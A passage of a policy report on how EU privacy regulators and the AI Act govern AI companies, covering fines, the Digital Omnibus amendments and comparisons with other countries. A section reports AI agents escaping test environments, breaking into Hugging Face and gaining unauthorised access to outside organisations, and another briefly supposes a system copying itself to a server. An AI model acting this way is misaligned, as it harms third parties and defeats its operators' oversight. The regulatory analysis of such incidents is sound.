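| Germany | 499 | 48.1 million | 96,000 |
| Spain | 324 | 45.2 million | 140,000 |
| Italy | 190 | 15.0 million | 79,000 |
| Slovakia | 542 | 0.5 million | 865 |
| All 30 countries | 2,161 | 1.16 billion | 537,000 |

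Ireland and France together issued 4% of the fines, which made up 88% of the total amount. The AI fines were very large by Italian standards. Replika's fine of 5 million euros equals a third of the total the Garante imposed in 2025, and OpenAI's fine of 15 million euros equals that entire total.

The two generative AI fines were small by European standards. DLA Piper's *GDPR Fines and Data Breach Survey 2026* (2026) counts 7.1 billion euros in fines from May 2018 to January 2026, and these two make up less than 0.3% of that sum. CMS (2026) reports a lower total because it records only publicly known cases.

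It is also not unusual for data protection authorities to lose in court. PPC Land, using data compiled by the firm Alliance Risk, reports that courts have annulled or companies are contesting fines worth about 2.8 billion of the 7.1 billion euros. More than a quarter of that 2.8 billion is a single fine of 746 million euros against Amazon, which a Luxembourg court annulled in the same month as OpenAI's. The court largely upheld the findings against Amazon but ruled that the authority had not properly assessed fault and proportionality. In OpenAI's case, by contrast, no court has examined the findings.

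According to McCann FitzGerald's *EDPB 2025 Annual Report*, the EDPB adopted no binding decisions in 2025, for the second year in a row, and sees this as a sign of growing agreement among the authorities. The AI cases suggest another explanation, which is that informal supervision can keep a dispute, such as the one between Hamburg and Ireland over Meta, out of the statistics without resolving it.

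### Independence and existing powers

DAC Beachcroft's *The role of the GDPR in regulating AI* describes data protection authorities as "interim guardians" that deal with AI risks while legislators work on dedicated rules. Thomas Fuchs, the Hamburg Commissioner, told MLex that these authorities were the obvious bodies to oversee the privacy aspects of AI. The Law Society of Ireland's *Give data watchdogs key AI role* (2024) reports that the EDPB went further in July 2024 and asked governments to put the authorities in charge of supervising high-risk AI systems.

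The best argument for data protection authorities remains their existing powers over foreign companies, which let the Garante stop ChatGPT ten days after the leak. Their independence also matters. A government that wants investment from AI companies has a reason to go easy on those companies, and the GDPR protects the authorities from political instructions.

Barczentewicz, in *The EDPB's AI Opinion Shows the Need for GDPR Enforcement Reform*, sees that independence as a defect and argues that authorities try to maximise privacy and give too little weight to economic growth, innovation and free speech. In this view, balancing such interests is a political task for accountable officials. Alternatively, an authority with a broader mandate could impose the penalties, or privacy regulators could bring their cases before ordinary courts.

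The authorities did not put privacy above everything else in these cases. The DPC let Meta train on old posts without consent, and the Brazilian authority lifted its suspension after two months. Pesch criticises European regulators and courts for a "wait and see" attitude towards large AI companies. Ordinary courts might not do better than the authorities, since the judges in Cologne had to decide within days on limited evidence.

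The DPC's independence from companies is also disputed. In September 2025 Ireland appointed Niamh Sweeney, who had worked in public policy for Facebook Ireland and WhatsApp, as one of its three data protection commissioners. noyb called her a "US big tech lobbyist", according to PPC Land. The DPC has since fined Google 403 million euros, and there is no public evidence that the appointment has influenced an AI case.

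### Too few technical staff

Vincenzo Tiani of the Future of Privacy Forum expects authorities to rely partly on consumer groups and the media, because they don't have the resources to cover all the AI products (IAPP's *How DPAs are trying to keep up with AI advances*). Authorities already do this, as the Garante did with Replika and the ChatGPT leak.

The EDPB has tried to help by paying outside experts and training the authorities' staff. An October 2025 course on AI and AI auditing brought together 50 participants from 24 countries. One expert finished a report on supervising complex algorithms in March 2024, but the Board took ten months to publish it.

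AI is also adding to the authorities' ordinary work. Lower Saxony's authority received 4,022 complaints in 2025, about 70% more than the year before. DataAgenda's *NewsBox Datenschutz Ausgabe 11/2026* (2026) attributes part of the increase to chatbots that draft complaints for people. Chatbots help people who could not have written a formal complaint themselves, but officials have to read every submission, including some AI-written ones that run to several pages and cite invented case numbers.

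noyb doubts that money is the main problem. The Dutch authority's budget grew by 62% in four years, but in 2023 it imposed only 1.98 million euros in fines on a budget of almost 37 million. Fines are a poor measure of what an authority achieves, however, and the next year it fined Clearview AI 30.5 million. More money would be most useful if it paid for engineers who could test a model or check a company's filter.

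### Different answers in different places

Arnal (2025), in *AI at Risk in the EU*, counts up to 46 different views on the same law: those of the 27 member states, the 16 German states, and Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. When DeepSeek's app appeared, Italy banned it, while France and Spain opened investigations. Britain has broadly the same law but only one authority. Meta announced in September 2024 that it could go ahead in Britain, about three months after pausing, while its pause in the EU lasted 11 months. Arnal concludes that the EDPB needs a stronger role.

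The British comparison is useful but incomplete, because the ICO did not formally approve Meta's training and Meta still had to be able to prove that the training was lawful. Italy, France and Spain chose different first steps against DeepSeek, but they did not necessarily disagree about the law. The Hamburg thesis, which the EDPB rejected within five months, is better evidence for Arnal's concern. The split among the Canadian offices suggests that the problem also exists outside Europe.

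Zhou (2025) finds that national enforcement of the GDPR has been inconsistent, inefficient and weak as a deterrent, and expects similar problems under the AI Act because it also relies heavily on national authorities. A stronger central body would reduce the differences between countries but would not necessarily make the rules clearer, since the EDPB itself declined to say how much memorisation is too much.

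### Costs to users and small developers

G'sell (2025) argues in *Statutory Obsolescence in the Age of Innovation* that strict measures in one country can cut people and businesses off from advanced technology. Economists who studied the ban on ChatGPT found a brief disruption of this kind. So far the loss of access has usually been short or partial, though Replika's Italian users waited 140 days.

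G'sell also argues that the GDPR's rules on accuracy and erasure may be impossible to apply to generative AI. Any body that replaced the authorities would face the same problem if it enforced the same law. The authorities have accepted partial remedies, such as blocking an answer that the company cannot correct.

Barczentewicz argues that uncertainty deters investment even if an authority never issues a ban, and that a founder with a choice would avoid the EU. The proposed remedy is a safe harbour, in which an authority publicly promises not to act against companies that meet clear conditions. This would help small developers most, since large firms can pay lawyers and spend months discussing their plans with the DPC. But one authority's promise would not bind the others or stop people from suing. Neither Barczentewicz nor Arnal measures how many projects the uncertainty has prevented, so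 the size of the effect is unknown.

Pesch suggests another way to reduce uncertainty: companies could train and test models solely for research, which the GDPR treats more favourably, and give regulators the resulting evidence on privacy risks before releasing a product. This would answer some questions that the Cologne court had to guess at. Its weakness is that authorities would have to make sure companies did not quietly turn research models into commercial ones.

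### Risks that involve no personal data

Even a well-staffed data protection authority with clear rules could not deal with some of the most serious risks of AI. Arnal contrasts the GDPR, which gives rights to people whose data a company processes, with the AI Act, which focuses on developing the technology safely. If a chatbot explains how to make a nerve agent without revealing anything about an identifiable person, the authority has no violation to investigate.

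The same limit applies to loss of control, where an AI system pursues aims its operators did not intend and they cannot stop it. If such a system copied itself to another company's server, privacy law would apply only if personal data were involved. An impact assessment under the GDPR can cover many kinds of harm to people, but only if the harm results from processing their data. A developer could improve its compliance by filtering every name out of a training dataset without making the model any less capable of causing harm.

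The GDPR covers security only where personal data is involved. The theft of a model's weights is therefore a personal data breach only if the model contains such data, which is still unresolved. If criminals use an AI system to steal a hospital's patient records, the hospital must notify the authority, but the system's developer does not have to unless it was also responsible for those records.

Supervising these risks requires different expertise. MLex's *Fragmented AI oversight looms in EU as governments plan their own regulators* notes that AI oversight includes investigating dangers to health and safety and removing harmful systems from the market, which goes beyond what privacy regulators can currently do. Fuchs's claim is therefore easier to defend than the EDPB's, since it covers only privacy. But a body that tests models for dangerous capabilities would have little reason to take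 up a false murder story about one private individual in Norway.

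## How dedicated AI law takes over and privacy law is rewritten

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to investigate and fine the developers of large AI models under the AI Act, whether or not a case involves personal data. Data protection authorities still enforce the GDPR against the same companies, but that law may soon change. In October 2026 the EU's governments backed amendments that would make it easier for companies to justify training AI on personal data.

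### The AI Act's timetable

The AI Act bans a few uses of AI. It sets detailed duties for high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. It also sets separate duties for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and include the models behind ChatGPT. The dates below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

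| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce those duties, and rules on telling people when they are dealing with AI |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on "nudifier" systems and on AI that generates child sexual abuse material; end of a grace period for marking AI-generated content |
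| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices |

The last three dates come from the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amended the Act. Parliament approved it in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). It entered into force on 27 July, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have started to apply. Those rules will therefore apply to AI hiring tools 16 months later than planned. Until then, a rejected applicant who suspects that such a tool was unfair has to rely on other laws, including the GDPR.

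### What the Commission can do

Every developer of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of the content used to train it. Developers must also keep technical documentation, unless the model is free and open-source and is not among the most advanced. Developers of the most advanced models must also notify the European Commission about them and reduce their systemic risks, meaning risks of harm on a very large scale. Most of these companies have signed a voluntary code of practice on how to do this, according to the Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

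For the first year the Commission could not punish anyone who ignored these duties. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that it can now investigate, order corrective measures and impose fines. Article 92 of the Act lets it evaluate a model itself, and Article 93 lets it require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall one. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. That percentage is lower than the GDPR's 4%, but the GDPR gives regulators no equally clear power to recall a model.

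The Act also avoids the dispute that led to the Garante losing its fine against OpenAI. It covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Only the Commission enforces the rules on these models, so a company cannot change its supervisor by opening an office in another country. But the Commission is a political body that wants Europe to attract AI investment, and it lacks the independence of a data protection authority.

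The Commission's AI Office, which does this work, prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" with companies, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). These dialogues resemble the Irish DPC's informal reviews and could leave other developers just as uninformed.

### AI agents that left their test environments

The first major test of these powers concerns conduct that privacy law would barely cover. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic said a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

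Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but it considered them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in October that such requests had gone to the providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests cover outside evaluation, the monitoring of how people use the models, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

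The Commission is preparing to formally investigate both companies and could begin in December 2026 or January 2027, according to a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources and cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Officially, the Commission says only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

Under the AI Act, the Commission can ask whether the companies properly assessed the risk that an agent would escape and attack someone else's computers, even if the agents handled no personal data.

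It may still lose on the Act's scope. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines that as testing done to gather data, and neither company meant its agent to leave the test environment. If the companies win this argument, the Act will have a serious gap, because developers test their most capable models before anyone outside the company can use them.

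### How the two laws divide the work

Data protection authorities have a limited role under the AI Act. Article 74 requires each country to have its data protection authority or an equally independent body oversee high-risk systems used in policing, migration, border control, the courts and elections. Article 77 gives bodies that protect fundamental rights access to documents about high-risk systems. Police must notify the data protection authority whenever they use live facial recognition in public. Data protection authorities also take part in regulatory sandboxes that involve personal data. The amendments gave governments until August 2027 to set up these sandboxes.

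None of these tasks covers the models behind chatbots. According to EUbusiness, the amendments also confirm that the AI Office supervises a finished product if the same company developed both the product and its general-purpose model, with exceptions for areas such as policing and finance. ChatGPT is such a product. In 2024, the EDPB asked governments to put its members in charge of high-risk AI, and they were given part of that role, mostly for systems used by public authorities.

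The AI Act leaves the GDPR in force, so both laws can apply to the same model. A developer may satisfy the Commission with a complete summary of its training data and still have no legal basis for using those data.

| Situation | AI Act | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| A company trains a general-purpose model on scraped pages | A public summary of the content, and documentation unless the open-source exemption applies | Legal basis, notice and the right to object |
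| A chatbot falsely accuses a private person of murder | No duty to correct the statement | Accuracy, correction and erasure |
| An app creates a nude image from someone's photo | Banned since 2 December 2026 | Legal basis and data protection by design |
| An employer ranks job applicants with AI | High-risk duties from December 2027 | Legal basis, impact assessment and limits on automated decisions |
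| An agent hacks another company | Risk assessment and security, unless the research exemption applies | Duties concerning any personal data involved |

The new bans show how a dedicated rule can simplify a case. They cover selling, supplying and using systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. In its inquiry into Grok's images, the Irish DPC has to examine legal bases, safeguards and impact assessments. Under the bans, a regulator mainly has to show what the system does, and the maximum fine is 7% of turnover. The bans cannot apply to images made before December 2026, so the DPC's inquiry still matters for those.

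The AI Act and the GDPR also overlap on sensitive data. A lender that wants to know whether its system treats ethnic groups differently may need data on ethnicity, which Article 9 of the GDPR normally prohibits it from using. The AI Act originally made an exception for developers of high-risk systems. The amendments extended that exception (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026), even though the EDPB had identified the extension as a central concern in January (Pingen, *EDPB and EDPS Warn Against Weakening AI Act Safeguards*).

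### The proposal to amend the GDPR

On 19 November 2025, the same day it proposed the changes to the AI Act, the Commission proposed a second law to amend the GDPR and several other digital laws. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Commission promised savings of 5 billion euros by 2029. The Council, which represents the EU's governments, agreed on its position on 21 October 2026.

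| Subject | Commission's proposal | EDPB and EDPS, February 2026 | Council's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate interest for developing and running AI | Confirmed in a new Article 88c | Unnecessary | Kept, as Article 88bis |
| Sensitive data that remain in training data | A new exception to the ban | Support the aim but want stronger safeguards | Kept, with added safeguards |
| Definition of personal data | Narrower | Reject the change | Unchanged, with a new article on coded data |
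| Notifying authorities of data breaches | Only for high risks, within 96 hours | Support | Kept |

The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) objected most strongly to the new definition of personal data. Under the proposal, information would not be personal for an organisation that cannot identify the person, even if the organisation might pass it to someone who can. Their *Digital Omnibus* (2026) says that this goes beyond the Court of Justice's case law, including *EDPS v SRB*. They also opposed letting the Commission decide when pseudonymised data stop being personal.

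Europe's privacy watchdogs pointed out that Opinion 28/2024 already accepts legitimate interest as a basis for AI training in some cases. If lawmakers kept the article on AI training anyway, the watchdogs wanted it to mention the three conditions for legitimate interest, according to PPC Land's *Europe's privacy watchdogs reject Commission's plan to narrow GDPR protections* (2026). They also wanted any company relying on the exception for sensitive data to document that it had really tried to remove that data.

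### What the Council would allow

*Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives the fullest account of the Council's text. Under that text, a company could process personal data to develop or operate AI without consent, on the basis of legitimate interest. It would still have to weigh its interest against people's rights, because the new article refers to the existing legal basis in Article 6. Safeguards and the right to object under Article 21 would apply to such processing whatever its legal basis.

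The exception for sensitive data would cover only data that a company had collected incidentally. The company would have to delete any sensitive data it found or, if it could not do so for technical reasons, keep the data out of the model's answers and away from third parties. This is stricter in one respect than the Cologne judgment on Meta, which required removal only after the person concerned had asked. But a company that doesn't look for sensitive data will find little, so the rule's effect depends on how thoroughly companies have to search.

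The Council kept the current definition of personal data but put part of the Commission's idea into a new Article 25a. Data with the names replaced by codes would not be personal for a recipient who cannot identify anyone, but would become personal if that recipient passed them to someone who can. The EDPB would explain how to apply this. Luka, for example, could not use the article to exempt the chat snippets it says it stripped of names, because it held the original conversations, but an outside developer that received only the snippets might.

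None of this is law yet. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and it must then negotiate a final text with the Council.

### The arguments over the change

Supporters want lower costs and more certainty. Ireland chaired the Council's talks, and its minister of state for European affairs, Thomas Byrne, said the measures would "reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation", White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Some businesses wanted more simplification. The Swedish business confederation, Svenskt Näringsliv, complains in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that the Council has retreated from it.

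The privacy organisation noyb calls the Council's text a "digital expropriation". It argues companies' interests would automatically prevail over people's rights, even for chats written decades ago and for people who have never used an AI company's products. It also says the safeguards add nothing because the right to object and the duty to organise compliance already apply. Its chairman, Max Schrems, thinks the largest American companies would benefit most because they hold the most data.

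"Automatically" is too strong if the three conditions remain, as Cornelißen's account indicates. noyb itself acknowledged in February that companies would still need to apply the three-step test under the Commission's version (noyb's *Digital Omnibus*). But the amendment could influence its result. The Cologne court gave weight to the AI Act's general aim of making Europe a leader in AI, and a judge would give more weight to a sentence about AI in the GDPR itself.

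noyb is on firmer ground about the safeguards. The Commission's proposal mentioned an unconditional right to object, whereas Article 21 requires people to give reasons. Applying it to every legal basis would be a small improvement. It would not guarantee the simple opt-out that Meta offered after pressure from regulators.

The economic case is also open to doubt. The technologist Robin Berjon argues that the AI provisions create new legal uncertainty, which large foreign companies can handle more easily than small European ones. Berjon's *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security* cites the Commission's own estimate that all its simplification packages combined, including those unrelated to digital law, would save less than 12 billion euros a year, about 0.07% of the EU's economic output. Small developers might still gain from a clear statement that they may rely on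 legitimate interest, since they cannot spend a year discussing the question with the DPC. They would still have to carry out the same assessment as before.

Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the governments' position, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026), although noyb writes that Germany supported the AI provision. Both accounts may be right, since Germany's reported objections concerned trade secrets, cookie rules and the lack of an impact assessment. It could have accepted the AI provision while rejecting the package.

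### Which earlier cases would have been harder

The Council's text would have weakened some of the authorities' arguments since 2023, but few of their cases depended on those arguments alone.

| Case | Argument that would be weaker | Arguments that would remain |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy | Failure to notify the Garante of the leak | Poor notices, no age checks and no documented legal basis at launch |
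| Meta in Europe | Legitimate interest cannot cover older posts | Users need clear notice and a form that works |
| Grok's training | X had no legal basis | Users had no setting for objecting during the first ten weeks |
| Belgium's chatbot order | Training on sensitive chats requires explicit consent | The company did not inform users clearly |
| The DPC and AI agents, 2026 | Training on other people's private messages cannot be lawful | The people who wrote the messages could not expect it |
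| Replika, DeepSeek and Grok's images | Little or nothing | Age checks, security and safeguards |

The clearest change is that OpenAI would have had to notify an authority of the ChatGPT leak only if the leak was likely to pose a high risk to people. The Garante treated the failure to notify as a minor violation, so that part of the fine would have been hard to defend. The Garante could still have opened its investigation, because it learned of the leak from the press.

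The Hamburg Commissioner would have lost the most in the dispute with Meta. The Commissioner argued that people who posted years ago could not have expected the training, and Meta could have answered that the law expressly provided for it. The DPC would have had less reason to ask for the pause in June 2024. Meta might then have started on time with its original notices and objection form, without the improvements users gained from the delay.

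In Belgium, the result would depend on the meaning of "incidental". A company that trains on personal conversations with a chatbot knows that many will mention health or sexuality, so the presence of these data is hardly accidental. If the exception applied anyway, the company could filter out such passages instead of asking for explicit consent.

The emergency orders against Replika and ChatGPT would probably have survived under the Council's AI provision. The Garante based them partly on missing information for users and the lack of age checks, and the provision doesn't change the duties to provide either. DeepSeek's refusal to cooperate would have been just as unlawful.

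Pending cases are less predictable. If an amendment takes effect before the DPC decides its inquiry into Grok's training, X may argue that the milder law should apply. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives people accused of crimes the benefit of a later, lighter penalty. X would have to persuade a court that this principle also covers a GDPR fine, and that the amendment would have made its training lawful.

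### South Korea, Brazil and Canada

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires companies to tell users when a service uses generative AI and to label its output, and it sets further duties for "high-impact" systems and the largest models. The science ministry enforces it, while the PIPC remains responsible for personal data. The maximum fine is 30 million won, less than a third of what Scatter Lab had to pay over Iruda, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. AI companies there therefore still risk larger fines under privacy law, especially since September 2026, when its maximum penalty for serious or repeated violations rose to 10% of total turnover.

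Brazil would give its privacy authority, the ANPD, a larger role in supervising AI than the EU gives its own authorities. The Senate passed an AI bill in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies. Under the Senate's version, the ANPD would coordinate sector regulators and supervise AI in areas that have none. The ANPD, which suspended Meta's training, could then also deal with AI risks that involve no personal data. It would need different specialists for that work and would probably spend some of its time on disputes between regulators.

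Canada has no general AI law. The government's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act lapsed in January 2025 when the parliamentary session ended. The government has since turned to reforming the private-sector privacy law, which the Privacy Commissioner had to rely on in the OpenAI case.
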